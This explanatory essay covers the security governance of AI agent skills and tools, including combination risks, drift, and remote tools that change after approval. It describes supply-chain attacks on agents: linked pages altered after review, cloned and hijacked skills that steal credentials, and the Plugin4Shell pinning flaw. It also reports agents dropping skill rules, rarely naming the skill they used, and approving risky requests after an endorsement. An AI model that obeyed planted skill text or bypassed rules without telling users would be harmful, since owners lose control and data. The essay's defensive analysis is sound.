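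An agent's model strongly affects whether it follows a dangerous path. Xie and colleagues built 150 cases in which one skill finds a target, such as a file or device, and another acts on it. Agents caused harm in close to 0% of cases when they had only one of the skills, and in an average of 33.6% when they had both. With both skills, the rate ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4. A firm that changes its agent's model should therefore test the combinations again, even if the tools are the same.

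### Checking the whole set at once

Nobody at the firm is going to study 1,330 pairs and triples, so reviewing combinations may seem unmanageable. One reply is that only data flows and permissions need checking, and software can check those for the whole set. Wang and colleagues propose a test to run at each installation. Let *U* be the combined abilities of the installed tools and *V* those of the new one. The test flags the new tool if some forbidden combination *F* satisfies

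$$F \subseteq U \cup V \quad\text{and}\quad F \not\subseteq U$$

which means that the new tool completes a combination that was incomplete before. The test takes less than a millisecond. Because it pools the abilities of all the tools, it also covers triples and larger groups. If *F* is Willison's trifecta, the invoice agent's approved tools already have two of its parts, so the test would flag both (b) and (e).

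After the firm makes an exception, the test can miss later tools that create the same risk. Suppose the firm accepts the "send" function because a person approves each message. The test would not flag a later tool that opens a second outlet without that safeguard, because the forbidden combination was already complete. The firm would have to review every new outlet from then on. The test also relies on accurate labels, and Wang and colleagues' automatic labels agreed only slightly with a model's labels for the same skills.

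With those precautions, the reply works reasonably well for data theft. It fails when tools interfere with each other through their instructions.

### Conflicts that leave permissions unchanged

Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *One Skill Too Many*, reconstructed the skills installed in 20,947 public code repositories. They estimate that nearly one in four skills is installed alongside another for the same job. They tested 312 such pairs in Claude Code. Adding the similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill. The agents still completed just as many tasks.

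In one pair, the original skill forbade the agent to commit its work (record it in the project's history). The agent used the similar skill instead and committed the work. The user would rarely notice such a switch, because the agent's final reply named the skill it had used in only 0.9% of these cases.

Suppose the invoice firm's own skill for overdue suppliers has a rule that the agent must stop if a supplier's bank details have recently changed. The third-party skill in (d) does the same job without that rule. Installing it adds no permission or data flow, so the check on the whole set finds nothing. But the agent will sometimes use the new skill and draft a payment that the firm's own skill would have stopped.

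Models can follow a skill closely when it is loaded alone but drop many of its rules when a second skill is loaded with it. *One Skill Takes Over* (Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad, 2026) tested seven models on 16 pairs of skills, written for the study, for jobs such as commit messages and bug reports. The models followed 93–99% of a skill's rules when they had only that skill, and 61–62% when they had both. They often followed one skill and dropped the other's rules, including rules that didn't conflict with anything. Changing the loading order often changed which skill the models followed, and telling them which had priority didn't bring back the dropped rules.

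Much of the effect came from the worked example in each skill, which the models tended to copy. When Claude Opus 5.5 merged each pair into one file with a single example, the models followed 96–99% of the rules that were compatible with each other. These were invented formatting rules, so the figures for payment rules may differ. A firm that merges its skills also has to review the merged file as a new skill.

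One tool's output can also change how the agent judges its next step. In another of Xie and colleagues' experiments, agents installed a harmful skill in 1.1% of trials without an endorsement and in 83.9% after another skill had endorsed it. In a third experiment, they approved 15.7% of risky requests when the surrounding text was unrelated and 34.0% after a skill had given a favourable assessment that did not amount to authorisation. An endorsement is ordinary text from an approved skill, so a check for private data and untrusted text would not flag it.

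The firm can still avoid reading every pair of skills. Software can check permissions across the whole set at each change, while a person compares a new skill only with those that do the same job or whose output the agent might mistake for approval. When two skills overlap, the firm can also use the harness to enforce which one the agent uses. When Yan and colleagues blocked the agent's first attempt to open the similar skill, the agent switched to the original in 96% of cases.

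This comparison will miss some conflicts, because whether two skills compete can depend on a request that nobody has made yet. So the firm should run its test on past overdue payments with all the agent's other skills installed. If the results get worse, the firm can look for the cause with a method from *CoSA* (2026), a study of conflicts between skills. The firm repeats the task with only one of the suspect skills available and keeps everything else the same.

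## How an agent drifts from what was approved

Even a test of all the tools together shows only how the agent behaves on the day of the test. Six months later, the invoice agent will have more notes in its memory, someone may have reworded its instructions, and the model's supplier may have updated it. When a running system gradually departs from its baseline like this, engineers call it configuration drift. Server administrators have dealt with it for decades, and their methods differ in how much they assume anyone can know about a machine.

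### Drift in ordinary servers

*Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code* (Fowler, 2013) describes how drift begins when an engineer edits a configuration file during an outage and goes to bed, meaning to record the edit later. After years of such fixes, nobody fully understands how the server works, so people are afraid to change or replace it.

*Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) distinguishes three conditions for a group of machines. Under divergence, the machines move away from their baseline. Under convergence, a tool keeps checking and correcting selected files, so the machines move towards the baseline but never quite match it. Under congruence, every machine matches a complete description. The paper suggests asking how staff would rebuild their oldest, most complicated machine if they lost it. In a congruent organisation, software could repeat years of administrators' work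 in an hour.

To achieve congruence, a tool keeps a journal of every change since installation and applies the same changes in the same order to each machine. The order matters because one change can affect the result of the next. If *s* is the state of a machine and *f* and *g* are two changes, it may be that

$$f(g(s)) \neq g(f(s))$$

Traugott and Brown cite work on Red Hat Linux showing that the order of installing packages can matter even when the packages declare no dependency on each other. The problem is worse when a tool can alter itself, since each change may affect the tool's ability to make the next one. An agent that edits its own instructions has this problem, because it follows the edited instructions when making every later edit.

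Congruence assumes that administrators can describe the whole desired state, apart from user data and logs. Traugott and Brown define that state by the disk's contents because they think those can be fully described, unlike behaviour.

Mark Burgess's configuration tool CFEngine requires less knowledge from the administrator, who has to know the desired state of the parts it manages but not the state they start in. *Computer Immunology* (1998) explains that the administrator describes how the system should look, and CFEngine makes corrections until it looks that way and then does nothing. Burgess's later essay *Testable System Administration* compares this to satellite navigation, where the driver enters a destination and the device finds a new route when a road is closed. The corrections can run in any order as long as they don't interfere with each other, so that *f*(*g*(*s*)) = *g*(*f*(*s*))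 for corrections *f* and *g* and a state *s*. Burgess admits that real systems meet this condition only partly, because software packages create dependencies between their parts.

The debate over ordered sequential control was never settled. Burgess, in *3 Myths and 3 Challenges*, calls such control a myth. Traugott and Brown object that a convergent tool ignores any file nobody listed, and a difference in such a file may be harmless today but break an update in two years. *Configuration Synchronization* (2013) estimates that teams define only 5% to 20% of a server's configuration and leave the rest at its defaults. This usually works, but the unmanaged part drifts further the longer the server runs.

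Fowler's answer was to replace servers instead of altering them. *Immutable Server* (2013) describes how staff change a base image, which is a master copy of the server, run automated tests on it and then replace the running servers with fresh copies. They have to know what is in the image, but not what has happened to a running server, because they will destroy it. Any data worth keeping has to be stored elsewhere.

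### What an agent's baseline would record

All three methods depend on a description of the approved system. A complete description of the invoice agent would cover six parts. The firm can check some of them with a cryptographic fingerprint, which is a short string that software computes from a file. The string changes if anyone alters a single character of the file.

| Part | What the firm records | Can it take a fingerprint? |
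|---|---|---|
| Model | Provider, exact version, settings such as reasoning effort | Only if it holds the model's files |
| Instructions | The full text | Yes |
| Memory | Every note, and the rule for choosing which notes to load | Yes, but the notes change with use |
| Tools and skills | Versions, code, descriptions, accepted inputs | Yes, for local copies |
| Permissions | Accounts, file access, actions that need approval, harness version | Yes, for local files; outside accounts need a separate check |
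| Remote services | Addresses, operators, published tool definitions | The definitions, but not the code behind them |

A fingerprint shows that a file has changed but not what changed or whether the change matters. The firm therefore needs to keep a copy of each approved file to compare with the current one.

The model is the most important part, and a firm that rents one can't take its fingerprint. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that a provider can update a hosted model without changing the address customers use to reach it. Published evaluations may then describe a different model from the one in use, a problem *Silent Updates* (2026) examines.

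Customers can look for such changes from outside. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) monitored 189 model endpoints (the addresses that customers' software calls) from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, a program requested a single token (a word or part of a word) from each endpoint and recorded the probabilities the model gave to the possible tokens. The program flagged lasting shifts in these probabilities as suspected changes. It found 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, and 34 of the changes affected open-weight models, which anyone can download and which users might expect to stay the same. There was no record of the true changes, and new serving software could also shift the probabilities, so the figure isn't a count of replaced models. Still, the results show that a model's name is weak evidence of what is running.

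When a provider announces a new model version, *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending the agent until it passes validation again. This is very disruptive for a routine upgrade, but a model that is better on average can still be worse at particular tasks, possibly including the firm's.

### Why an unchanged agent can behave differently

Even if every part matched the baseline, the agent might not give the same answer twice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which a Qwen3 model was asked 1,000 times to describe the physicist Richard Feynman. The model ran at temperature 0, where it always picks the most probable next token, yet it gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight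 said "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (*a* + *b*) + *c* can differ slightly from *a* + (*b* + *c*). A server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds. When two words are almost equally probable, the tiny difference can change which one the model picks. With calculations that don't depend on the number of requests, all 1,000 answers were identical, but a speed test with a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. A firm that runs its own model can accept slower answers to make them repeatable, while one that rents a model depends on the provider to offer this.

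A rounding difference can change a word in an agent's output, and a different word can lead to a different tool call. If the agent then saves a note about what happened, the rounding difference can affect its work for months.

### How two copies come apart

Suppose the firm installs a copy of the approved invoice agent in each of two offices. The first office has reliable suppliers, and its agent notes that small price differences are usually rounding and can be ignored. The second office receives a run of duplicate invoices in the first month, and its agent notes that anything unusual should go to a person. By summer, the first agent drafts a payment for an invoice that the second would stop, although nobody at the firm has changed either of them.

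Identical agents can diverge even when they do the same tasks. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on web-browsing tasks with two kinds of memory. One kind stored procedures from successful tasks, and the other, called ReasoningBank, stored lessons from successes and failures. They ran each agent three times on the same tasks in the same order. In 17 of 24 comparisons, scores varied more between runs with memory than without it. On 109 tasks involving maps, the gap between the best and worst runs was 2.8 percentage points without memory and 8.3 with ReasoningBank. Three runs give only a rough measure of variation.

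Changing the order of the tasks did more harm. In the usual order, which starts with easy tasks, ReasoningBank raised the success rate by 1.5 points, a gain small enough to be chance. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, performance fell 4.5 points below that of the agent without memory. Some of the agents' notes contained advice to use programming interfaces, although the agents had only a browser. Giving the note-writing model better information about the environment and the tasks recovered 31% of the loss. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) also found that reversing the order of five learning episodes, with everything else fixed, changed which of the tested methods performed best.

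These results support Traugott and Brown's claim that order matters, but a journal of tasks would not be enough to rebuild an agent, because the three runs received the same tasks in the same order and still diverged. To reproduce the agent, the firm has to save the notes along with everything else in the baseline.

### Drift in deployed agents

Few people have measured drift in agents that do real work. *Persistent AI Agents in Academic Research* (Alzahrani, 2026) gives an unusually long record of one agent, which helped a medical researcher for 306 days, until December 2026. Between late May and December, its memory grew from 502 to 1,627 files, while its skill files fell from 57 to 50. The main service it used to reach its models also changed. Alzahrani counted files and events but did not test whether the agent behaved differently, so the study shows only how much a configuration can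 change in half a year.

People's requests drift as well. In a long trial of an agent in smart glasses, *VisionClaw* (2026) found that participants began with simple questions about topics such as weather and news. In later weeks, when the agent had more skills and memory, they asked for briefings that drew on their calendars, emails and notes. A review that tested only the early requests would have missed much of what the agent later did.

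The clearest evidence of changed behaviour comes from Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays. On March 26, it released a change meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every turn. On April 16, it added an instruction limiting the length of the model's messages, which, combined with other prompt changes, made the model's code worse.

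Each change had looked acceptable. Internal tests of the lower effort setting showed slightly worse results and much shorter delays. The bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of tests. Weeks of testing measured no decline from the new instruction, and only a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop. Because the changes reached different users at different times, the combined effect "looked like broad, inconsistent degradation", and Anthropic at first struggled to tell it from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by April 20.

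In an outside audit reported by InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that the agent had shifted from doing research first towards editing first. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of the audit's claims, but a customer who changed no local files could still have had a noticeably different agent in April than in February.

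*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reports more dramatic figures, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% in drifting systems. But these figures come from 847 simulated workflows, so they reflect the simulation's assumptions and are weak evidence of how often real agents drift.

### Many changes below the threshold

Anthropic at least tested its three changes. A firm that requires review only for large changes may let dozens of small ones through untested. Suppose each has a 2% chance of breaking an assumption of the original review, such as the assumption that the agent never sees payroll data. The formula that Xie and colleagues use for combinations of skills then puts the chance that at least one of 40 changes breaks an assumption at

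$$1 - (1 - 0.02)^{40} \approx 0.55$$

or about 55%. Each change was a reasonable risk, but the firm now has worse than even odds that its review still holds.

The 2% is illustrative, and a firm would have to estimate its own figure, perhaps by checking a sample of past changes. The true chance is lower if risky changes tend to cluster, for instance because one careless developer made them, and higher if some changes break an assumption only in combination.

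Small changes also add up unnoticed when reviewers compare each version only with the one before it. Suppose an agent has to flag any invoice that differs from the order by more than €50. Staff find it flags too many, so they raise the limit by 10%, and some months later by another 10%. After eight such increases the limit is €107, more than double the approved figure, though no single increase looked important. Comparing each new limit with the approved €50 would have exposed the trend.

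### Limits, scheduled reviews and rebuilding

One remedy is a cumulative limit, which triggers a review once enough small changes build up. If each change carries a 2% risk and the firm will accept a total risk of 10%, it can allow five changes between reviews. This limit suits an agent that changes only when staff update it. An agent that learns would reach it almost at once. Alzahrani's agent had a net gain of about six memory files a day, so if each counted as a change, someone would have to review the agent daily.

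The firm could instead limit the total change in behaviour. It would regularly run the agent on the same past invoices and order a review when the results differed too much from those of the approved version. Until then, the agent could learn freely, but the method depends on good tests. With fifty test cases, a 3% drop like the one Anthropic missed would mean one or two more failures, which the firm could easily mistake for chance.

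Reviewing at fixed intervals catches changes that nobody recorded, including a silent update to the model or a remote tool. But a harmful change that arrives at a random time will go unnoticed for half the interval on average, or about six weeks with quarterly reviews. The agent can keep learning between reviews, though the reviewer may then face hundreds of new notes at once. Removing a bad note also doesn't remove later notes that the agent based on it.

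Rebuilding the agent from its baseline every week or month stops local changes from accumulating. It doesn't undo any changes the provider has made to a rented model, and it deletes what the agent has learned. *Syll* (2026) compared a personal assistant that kept its files with one that lost them after each session, over a simulated month of weekly project reports. Both could learn a user's preferences within a session, but from the second week only the assistant that kept its files could apply them when the user made a short request for the usual report.

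An agent doesn't always perform worse after losing what it has learned, however. *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) compared agents that could learn between tasks with frozen copies. The coding agent Codex scored 3.46 points higher when it could learn, but one group of tasks accounted for the gain, and without that group it scored 1.68 points lower than its frozen copy. *Hippo* (2026) found that an agent that kept adding experience without consolidating it eventually performed worse than an agent with no memory. A firm should therefore compare its agent with a freshly rebuilt copy before assuming that a reset would make it perform worse.

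Server administrators avoid the loss by storing data outside the server and reconnecting it after a rebuild. This is harder with an agent because its notes mix data with instructions. The agent may record a supplier's new address, which is a fact, in the same file as "small price differences can be ignored", which is a rule. The firm could separate them by moving facts into the supplier database and treating rules as proposed changes to the instructions, which someone must approve. It could then delete the rest of the memory at each rebuild without losing much. This takes staff time and slows the agent's learning, since a useful rule has to wait for approval.

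Any check strict enough to stop bad lessons will also reject some good ones. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) measured this with simulated robots that kept retraining their skills. A test before release stopped all 12 faulty updates the team had planted, but also rejected 22.5% of the sound ones. The rates for an invoice agent would differ, but its owner faces the same trade-off. Qin and colleagues also warn that an old version of a skill may no longer suit an environment that has changed since its training. Likewise, an agent rebuilt in July from January's baseline would have January's instructions, even if the firm had changed its payment policy in the spring.

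## Outside tools that change after approval

Rebuilding the invoice agent from its baseline restores every file the firm holds, but not a tool that runs on another company's server or a web page that the agent reads when it follows an installed skill. Other people control those and can change them at any time after the firm approves them.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. A program checks something, uses it later and assumes that nothing has changed in between. Guo and colleagues warn that a skill can pass an audit and then behave differently when it runs. If *x*₀ is the content the reviewer examined and *x*ₜ is the content the agent uses at a later time *t*, the review is good evidence about the tool only while

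$$x_t = x_0$$

In ordinary programs, the gap between checking something and using it often lasts a fraction of a second, but the invoice firm might review a tool in January and use it every day until December. A more careful review in January wouldn't help much, because an attacker who expects one can wait until it is over to add anything harmful.

### What a tool server can change

The operator of an approved MCP server can later add tools or change an existing tool's description, inputs or code. If the operator reworded the supplier look-up's description to require the full invoice with every request, the agent would probably start sending full invoices. Red Hat (2026), a software company, warns that changing what a server returns "requires no commit, passes no review" on the customer's side. A plugin can specify the exact server address the agent connects to, but the operator still controls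 which tools that server offers and how they work.

MCP recommends change notices, but these only partly address the problem, because a dishonest operator can choose not to send them. The firm's harness should therefore fetch the tool list at the start of every session and compare it with the approved copy, even if no notice has arrived. It should use the agent's own login, since a server may offer different tools to different accounts.

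| Change on the server | Does MCP recommend a notice? | Would comparing the lists reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Yes | Yes |
| A new description or new inputs | Yes | Yes |
| New code behind the same definition | No | No |
| Different text or data in the results | No | No |

Even if a tool's definition matches the approved version, its code may do more than the definition describes. Guo and colleagues cite a study of 10,240 MCP servers in which about 13% had undocumented high-risk operations.

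The firm can limit the damage from hidden changes by restricting the agent's account permissions. If the account can read mail and save drafts but can't send, new code on the server can't send from the firm's mailbox either. But these restrictions don't protect data the agent has already passed to the server, because the operator can do what it likes with its copy. To protect that data, the firm depends on the operator's honesty and on its contract with the operator.

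### What pinning fixes

Pinning means fixing a tool to one exact version, usually by a cryptographic fingerprint of its contents. Git, the system that most developers use to record versions of their code, identifies each commit by a fingerprint of 40 characters. Each character can take 16 values, so there are 16⁴⁰, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸, possible fingerprints, and two different versions will practically never share one by accident. If *h* is the function that computes the fingerprint, the harness should install a package only when

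$$h(x_t) = h(x_0)$$

A name is a weaker guarantee because what it refers to can change. Red Hat gives the example of automated jobs that refer to a branch, a line of development that keeps changing. Each time such a job runs, it executes whatever is on the branch at that moment.

A working pin prevents a new version of a package from silently replacing the approved one. It doesn't protect against a package that was already malicious when the firm approved it, or against anything the package downloads later. A remote tool's code never reaches the firm, so the firm can pin only the tool's definition. Pinning also depends on the installing program checking the fingerprint.

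### AIR's test skill

In June 2026, the security firm AIR published an experiment with a skill for designing web pages. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that the skill file contained no malicious code. It told the agent to set up a real design tool by following the tool's online documentation, but the link led to a site AIR controlled. AIR changed the site's content after the skill had passed its checks.

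*A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that every scanner AIR tried, including scanners from Cisco and Nvidia, had marked the skill as safe. AIR promoted the skill with an Instagram advertisement and says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. The changed content was harmless by design and collected only the user's email address.

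The figure of 26,000 comes only from AIR, which sells protection against this kind of attack. Hoppe found independent traces of the experiment on GitHub, including the request to add the skill to a public collection, the review of that request and the skill itself, which was still available in late September. The skill therefore did pass a review, though the number of agents it reached is uncertain.

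It is hard to blame the reviewer. Many legitimate skills send the agent to online documentation because the instructions for a new product change often. This skill's only flaw was the address, which a reader could have caught only by knowing the design tool's real one.

Pinning the skill wouldn't have helped, because the skill's own files never changed. By approving those files, the reviewer also unintentionally approved whatever the linked page might later contain. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes criminals using a similar method in a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which skills directed agents to fetch and run a program that stole passwords and other credentials.

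A firm could copy the documentation into the skill's folder, then review and pin it with everything else. The copy will go out of date, so someone has to refresh it. Alternatively, the firm could let the agent read outside pages but have the harness block it from installing anything that isn't on an approved list. Hoppe advises writing skills yourself, which avoids strangers' instructions but gives up the benefit of their work.

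### Cloned skills and hijacked repositories

Attackers cloned existing AI skills, published the clones and later added code that stole credentials, according to an investigation by Zenity Labs, a security research group. TechRadar reported the findings in August 2026 in *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. By Zenity's count, dozens of dangerous variants had millions of installs in total, and one family of skills had 1.7 million downloads. The number of victims may be much lower, since one user can download a skill many times and some users may have removed it before the attackers added the malicious code.

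Pinning a clone while it was still harmless would have protected a firm from the later change, but a firm that arrived after the change would have pinned the malicious version, perhaps reassured by the download count. By releasing a harmless version first, the attackers could collect downloads and a clean history before making the clone malicious. Guo and colleagues audited ClawHub's most downloaded skills and also concluded that popularity is a poor guide to security.

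Attackers can also take over a skill that someone else built. AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, published in September 2026, cites the firm's earlier investigation of 925 skills already in use. AIR says attackers could hijack these skills by taking over their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents. These counts, too, come from AIR alone. An organization that had approved a trusted author, but had not pinned the skill's content, could have received the new owner's code under the old author's name.

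### Plugin4Shell

Plugin4Shell is AIR's name for a flaw in the pinning itself. It affected the coding agents Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI from Google. A marketplace would review a plugin and pin it to the reviewed commit. The agents requested that commit but didn't check that the code they received matched it. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the pinned version.

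*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the repair as one line of code that compares the installed version with the pin and stops if they differ. AIR argues that a marketplace can't fully solve the problem because the missing check belongs in the agent.

Victims didn't have to do anything for the attack to work. Trent notes that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so an attacker could replace a harmless plugin that was already installed. The attacker needed control of the plugin's repository, which limits who could carry out the attack. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists a plugin author who turns malicious, a stolen account and a change of repository ownership as ways an attacker could have that control.

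AIR says it found the flaw in May and told all four companies in June. In late September, Digital Matters compared AIR's account with the companies' own pages.

| Agent | Response | Public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Fixed in version 2.1.179, released on June 16 | AIR says Anthropic confirmed the fix, but the release notes don't mention it |
| Codex | Fixed in version 0.146.0 | OpenAI's list of changes includes a check on plugin commits |
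| GitHub Copilot | No fix reported by late September | Digital Matters found no such check in the list of changes |
| Gemini CLI | No fix planned | AIR says Google confirmed this; Google has moved consumer users to another product |

OpenAI's entry is the best independent evidence that the check was missing. AIR itself is the source of the claims that the flaw exposed millions of agents and that its own customers were safe. According to Digital Matters, by mid-September the flaw had no number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and none of the four companies had published a security advisory. AIR's account contradicts GitHub's documentation, which described a pinned install as immune to changes in a repository's branches.

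A firm can review a plugin, pin it to the reviewed version and still run different code. To guard against this, the firm can use a separate program to compute the fingerprint of the plugin's files on disk and compare it with the fingerprint of the approved copy. The program should do this before the agent loads the files, and the agent shouldn't be able to alter the program or the stored fingerprints.

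### How common malicious skills are

These cases show that outside tools can become harmful, but not how often this happens. The largest study with confirmed cases is *Do Not Mention This to the User*, by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026). In January 2026, they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, which index public repositories without vetting them.

They first searched every skill for 14 suspicious patterns, such as code that reads passwords or sends data to an outside address. A language model helped examine the written instructions, where a harmful request can take many forms. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the total.

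They then ran each candidate in a sealed environment with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its files, network connections and system calls. They ran each one three to five times with varied inputs. Of the candidates, 762 did something suspicious, such as sending a fake key to an outside address. Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 and confirmed 157 as malicious.

The 157 malicious skills made up 0.16% of the original collection, or about one skill in 630. The registries removed all of them after Liu and colleagues reported them. One actor, who imitated well-known brands, was responsible for 54.1% of the malicious skills, so the rate could change considerably with the activity of a few people.

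The true rate in January was probably higher, because Liu and colleagues never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern and limited each test to 60 seconds. A skill that did nothing harmful until later could have passed, as could one like AIR's if its linked page was still harmless on the day of the test.

An earlier audit described by Guo and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of 31,132 skills. Skills that included scripts were 2.12 times as likely to have one. The overall rate is more than 160 times that of confirmed malicious skills, but the audit counted 14 kinds of weakness, whether or not anyone had put them there on purpose. It searched for risky patterns, and couldn't distinguish bad intent from a developer's mistake or show that the risky code would ever run. Reading a password from the computer's settings, for example, may be theft or may be how the skill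 logs in to a service its user asked for.

Other counts differ again, because each used its own sample and its own definition of a bad skill.

| Source | Skills examined | What counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two registries | Malicious behaviour, confirmed by running the skill and by human review | 0.16% |
| Cisco's scanner, as cited by Liu and colleagues | A scan of public skills | A finding the scanner rated critical | 10.7% |
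| Snyk's ToxicSkills study, as cited by Trent | A set of public skills | At least one critical issue, including exposed passwords | 13.4% |
| Earlier audit, as cited by Guo and colleagues | 31,132 | At least one vulnerability, deliberate or not | 26.1% |
| Guo and colleagues | The 2,500 most downloaded on ClawHub | Any finding that kept the skill from a clean pass | 90.1% |

VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) covers 35,878 skills submitted to the service, which checks files for malware. People often submit a file because they already suspect it, while a marketplace may submit everything it publishes, so the share of malicious files depends heavily on who sends them in. The collection is more useful for studying how attackers hide instructions than for estimating how likely a marketplace skill is to be malicious.

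For the invoice firm, the confirmed rate is the most relevant to deliberate attacks, and the audit's 26.1% is more relevant to careless code. If the firm chose 20 skills at random from Liu and colleagues' collection, the chance of getting at least one of the confirmed malicious ones would be

$$1 - (1 - 0.0016)^{20} \approx 0.03$$

or about 3%. That is too high for software with access to payments, though a firm that chooses carefully should do better than chance. Counting skills may also understate the danger, because users don't spread themselves evenly across a marketplace. A single malicious skill with a million downloads matters more than a hundred that nobody installs.

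All these studies examined skills as they were when the researchers collected them, so none of the rates in the table measures how often an approved skill later becomes malicious. The firm would need that figure to decide how often to check.

### Approving exact content

In change (b), the operator of an approved server adds a "send" function. If the firm's approval covers the server as a whole, the agent can use the function immediately. If the approval covers only the exact definitions the reviewer read, the harness blocks the function because it isn't on the approved list. The approved tools keep working, so the agent can still process invoices while someone decides whether it should be able to send anything.

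The operator might instead add sending to the existing "draft" tool and update its description. The definition's fingerprint would then no longer match the approved one, and the approval should lapse until someone has reviewed the new version. The safest general rule for outside tools is to tie each approval to exact content, so that it lapses when the content changes.

The rule works only for content that the firm has recorded. For a skill, the record should cover the instructions, the scripts, any other software the scripts install and any outside page the agent must follow. For a remote tool, the record can cover the definition but not the code, so the firm also needs to restrict what the agent's login can do. If the operator changed the code of "draft" to send messages but left the definition alone, the approval wouldn't lapse, and only those restrictions could stop the messages.

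Any change to a tool alters its fingerprint and makes its approval lapse, whether the change corrects a comma in a description or adds a payment function. If twenty approvals lapse every week and nineteen of the changes are trivial, the reviewer may start approving them all unread. A lapse doesn't have to lead to a full review, because the rule requires only that someone with the authority to refuse looks at the difference. Software can show the reviewer the approved text beside the new text, so that a corrected comma takes a few seconds to approve.

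A lapsed approval affects local and remote tools differently. If a new version of a local PDF library appears, the firm can keep using the approved version while it reviews the new one. The operator of a remote tool has usually replaced the old version already, so the firm must either accept the change or go without the tool. A firm that can't pay its suppliers without a particular remote server should ask the operator to announce changes in advance or keep the old version available for a time.

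### Delayed security fixes

The rule's main drawback is that it holds back good updates as well as bad ones. When a developer repairs a security flaw in the PDF library, the fixed version has a new fingerprint, so the firm keeps running the flawed version until someone approves the replacement. Attackers can also use the published fix to find the flaw.

Anthropic released its fix for Plugin4Shell on June 16, and AIR made the flaw public 93 days later, on September 17. Digital Matters found that the nine release notes covered topics such as dropped connections, scrolling and plugin loading speed. A firm that used the notes to decide which updates were urgent would have had no reason to hurry. Delaying this update would have left the firm with a version of Claude Code that didn't check its pins, weakening the control that was supposed to make delaying safe.

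A rough calculation helps to show when waiting is worthwhile. Let *m* be the chance that an update is malicious, and *c* the chance that the firm or someone else discovers this during the waiting period. Let *s* be the chance that the update fixes a serious flaw, and *a* the chance that an attacker uses the flaw against the firm in the same period. If both kinds of attack would do equal harm, waiting reduces the risk when

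$$mc > sa$$

Suppose one update in 1,000 is malicious, with a 50% chance of being discovered during the wait, and one in 20 fixes a serious flaw, with a 1% chance of an attack through that flaw during the wait. The chance that waiting prevents harm then equals the chance that it causes harm, at 0.0005 per update, so the firm gains nothing by waiting. These numbers are invented, but they show that delaying every update can do as much harm as good. If attackers are already using a flaw, the chance of an attack during the wait is much higher, and the firm should install the fix quickly. If an update only adds features, waiting does not reduce security.

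Trent recommends turning off automatic updates wherever an agent doesn't fully verify what it installs. This is sensible for plugins from little-known authors, but less clearly right for the harness, because the firm already relies on the harness's maker for every other control. The firm could install the maker's security updates within a day and hold back third-party plugins for review. It would still have to test the agent after each harness update, because Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in the spring showed that a trusted supplier can accidentally make an agent worse.

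If the firm can't review an urgent fix in time, it can switch the tool off. Without the PDF library, the invoice agent would pass PDF invoices to staff. This would be slower, but the firm would avoid running either the flawed version or an unreviewed one.

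## Tools that agents write for themselves

If the firm switches off the PDF library, an agent that can run code may write its own PDF reader. No vendor supports such a tool, there is no approved copy to compare it with, and the agent can rewrite it whenever a task goes badly. Tying approval to exact content works for outside tools, but for tools the agent writes, it helps only if someone sees the content before the agent relies on it.

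### How an agent builds a library

Voyager, a Minecraft agent from 2023, kept the code from its successful tasks. *Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle such agents follow into four operations. The agent creates a tool, selects it from its library of tools when a later task seems to need it, reuses it for that task and refines it in response to feedback.

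A current example is Hermes, an open-source assistant from the AI company Nous Research. According to Nous Research's *Skills System*, Hermes has standing instructions to save a skill when it has worked out a procedure worth repeating, found a way past an error or received a correction from the user. A background review, which runs about every ten turns, can also write and revise skills without a request. In later sessions, the model receives a list of skill names with short descriptions and opens a skill's full text only when needed. If a skill is faulty, the agent usually patches the faulty passage, but it can also rewrite or delete the whole skill.

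By default, Hermes does all this without asking anyone. The owner can turn on a setting that holds every change to a skill until a person approves it.

The background review can also edit skills that Hermes didn't write, including ones from a marketplace. Nous Research's *Curator* explains that an edited marketplace skill counts as locally modified, so Hermes stops replacing it with newer versions. A firm could therefore stop receiving security fixes for a skill because its own agent had reworded it. Hermes's "pin" command protects a skill from deletion but not from the agent's edits, so it is much weaker than pinning an outside tool to an exact version.

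### Throwaway and saved scripts

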